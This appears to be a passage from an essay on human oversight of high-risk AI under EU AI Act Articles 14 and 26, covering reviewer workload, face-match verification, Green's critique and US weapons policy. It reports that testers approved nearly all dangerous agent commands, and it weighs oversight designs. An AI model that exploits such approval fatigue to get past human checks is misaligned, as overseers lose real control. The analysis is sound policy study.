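The provider and the deployer can easily each leave reviewer workload to the other. Suppose a provider tests its screens with reviewers who spend two minutes on each alert. A deployer then assigns one person to 600 alerts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. Reviewing them at two minutes each would require two and a half people. If the provider's instructions for use specify two minutes per alert, the deployer has a duty to follow them. If they don't, the two can blame each other, although the deployer would struggle to argue that it had given the reviewer the "necessary support".

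*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for designers. The questions about automation bias cover whether the system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, whether overseers see confidence scores or explanations, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions are sensible, but answering yes to them does not prove that oversight is effective. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to human-AI synergy.

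### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because standards, guidance and the national authorities were late.

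A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for high-risk products under Annex I. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already offers a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

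Under the amendment, providers and deployers now have to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still has the stricter requirement that overseers be competent. The amendment also gives older designs a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Until the duties apply, only contracts can settle whether a system's human fallback is real, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. A hospital or employer that wants evidence before then has to ask its supplier for it.

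### A face match, from search to arrest

Suppose police want to search recorded video from a railway station for a named robbery suspect. Software compares the suspect's photograph with every face in the recording and raises an alert when it finds a likely match. Once the high-risk duties apply, Articles 14 and 26 will divide the work as follows.

| Step | What people must do | What the law leaves open |
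|---|---|---|
| Starting the search | Police request authorisation from a court or a similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours | How police choose the recordings, within the limits of what is strictly necessary |
| Raising an alert | Nothing | How similar two faces must be, and whether anyone looks at faces the software did not flag |
| Checking the match | At least two competent people separately verify and confirm it, unless an exception applies | Whether they see the software's confidence score first, and how long they take |
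| Making an arrest | Police may not rely solely on the software's output | How much other evidence they need |

If the authority refuses authorisation, police must stop using the system for this search and delete the linked personal data. They don't need authorisation to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

The two-person rule is a parallel check against false matches, since either verifier can prevent the arrest. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm 4% of them. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both have seen the same high confidence score, the joint-miss formula gives 12%. The rule also makes the police lose more correct matches. If each officer independently rejects 10% of these, the police lose 19%, compared with 10% with a single officer.

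The word "separately" suggests that the second officer should not simply endorse the first one's verdict. But the Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. One of the two verifiers could therefore be an officer who chose the photograph, ran the search and hoped for a result.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore drop the second verifier where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, although the other oversight duties would remain.

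### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, in his view, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without correcting them, because an agency can point to the human overseer as a safeguard. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green's examples include face matching by police in London and Detroit.

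How badly human oversight fails depends on the task. Anthropic's testers stopped few dangerous commands, but the radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI and raised almost no extra false alarms. The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what an agency would have bought without the policy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) offers some indirect support, reporting that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. They could feel this trust even if that human never catches an error.

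Accountability requires an identifiable person or institution to answer for an AI system, but it does not require a person to check each output. Someone must be accountable because a court cannot punish software, and people affected by a decision want to know who made it. Li and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable even though no employee had approved the answer.

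Naming an overseer can weaken accountability if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk with 48 seconds per alert would probably fail this test, while the manager who set the workload might pass. Product liability is another way to keep responsibility with those who can fix the problem. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports an argument that a system people cannot effectively oversee could count as a defective product.

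The chance to contest a decision is a stronger reason to involve a person. Someone the software wrongly places at the station may be able to prove they were at work that day. The officer who hears the complaint then has information that the software and the two verifiers lacked, and is less likely to repeat their mistake. Article 26 makes complaints easier by requiring deployers of many kinds of high-risk system to tell people when they are subject to one, although special rules apply in law enforcement. But a complaint made after an arrest cannot prevent it, so the right to complain cannot replace a working check beforehand.

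Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. In the station example, the police could plant false matches among the normal cases and publish how many each pair of officers confirmed.

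Green's proposal addresses the first flaw better than Article 14 does, because it makes the overseer's performance a condition of using the system. But it would be slow and expensive, and public approval would not guarantee that the test results had been judged soundly. Green designed it for government agencies, while the AI Act also covers private companies. A public vote on every company's system would be impractical, but regulators could still require the test without the vote.

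### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. The US Defense Department issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023. The updated *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that applies to every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying ambiguities left over from the 2012 version.

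Suppose a commander launches an autonomous weapon to attack radar stations within a defined area for two hours, and the enemy jams the radio link. War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and places human judgment in the decision to authorise force before launch. On that reading, the commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the target type, area and time. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* instead interprets the directive as requiring commanders and operators to remain able to intervene and override, which is impossible once the link is lost. If Article 14 applied to weapons, this weapon would probably not comply, because nobody could stop it while it was in use.

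The directive is more explicit than Article 14 about testing. It requires rigorous verification and realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, although it defines "sufficient" no more precisely than "appropriate". This requirement is closer than Article 14 to Green's demand for prior evidence, but testing the weapon does not necessarily test the commander's judgment.

Such policies can also be difficult to carry out. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The department's guidelines encourage such monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the directive.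 The ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to support conclusions about the rest.

Directive 3000.09 is only department policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, completed on 10 June 2026, would write the phrase about human judgment into law.

### When the required person performs poorly

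Legal wording leaves designers many options. Singh and Szajnfarber argue that high-level definitions of human control obscure how many ways people and AI can work together, and expand two of these definitions into 11 specific architectures. These options matter when a designer knows that people perform poorly in the most obvious role.

An AI agent that controls valves and pumps in a city's water network is a high-risk use if it serves as a safety component. Article 14 doesn't require an operator to approve every command, and an operator who had to do so may approve nearly everything after a few hundred requests, as Anthropic's testers did. The designer could instead have fixed limits and a classifier check each command, while the operator approves the day's plan, watches pressure and water quality, and can stop the agent. The operator would still have every ability on the Article 14 list,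 but would not have to approve individual commands, which is the task people perform worst.

The law also permits designers to improve an oversight role they keep. They can hide the AI's opinion until the overseer has formed one, limit the number of cases per shift, or plant test cases and retrain overseers who miss them. Li and colleagues likewise accept that machines can do routine checks once someone has validated them, but want people to authorise the goals and standards. They add that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and power to act.

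Overrides are a more difficult problem, because the person's intervention may be the mistake. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the output "in any particular situation". It appears to allow procedures on when to do so, like the rule that pilots follow TCAS over a controller when the two conflict. But a deployer that punished every override would hardly give its overseers the authority that Article 26 requires.

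The two-person rule for biometric matches gives designers the least freedom. Where it applies, a police force cannot replace either verifier with a second algorithm, even one proven better at rejecting false matches. The force can still add that algorithm as a third check and require all three to confirm the match before an arrest.
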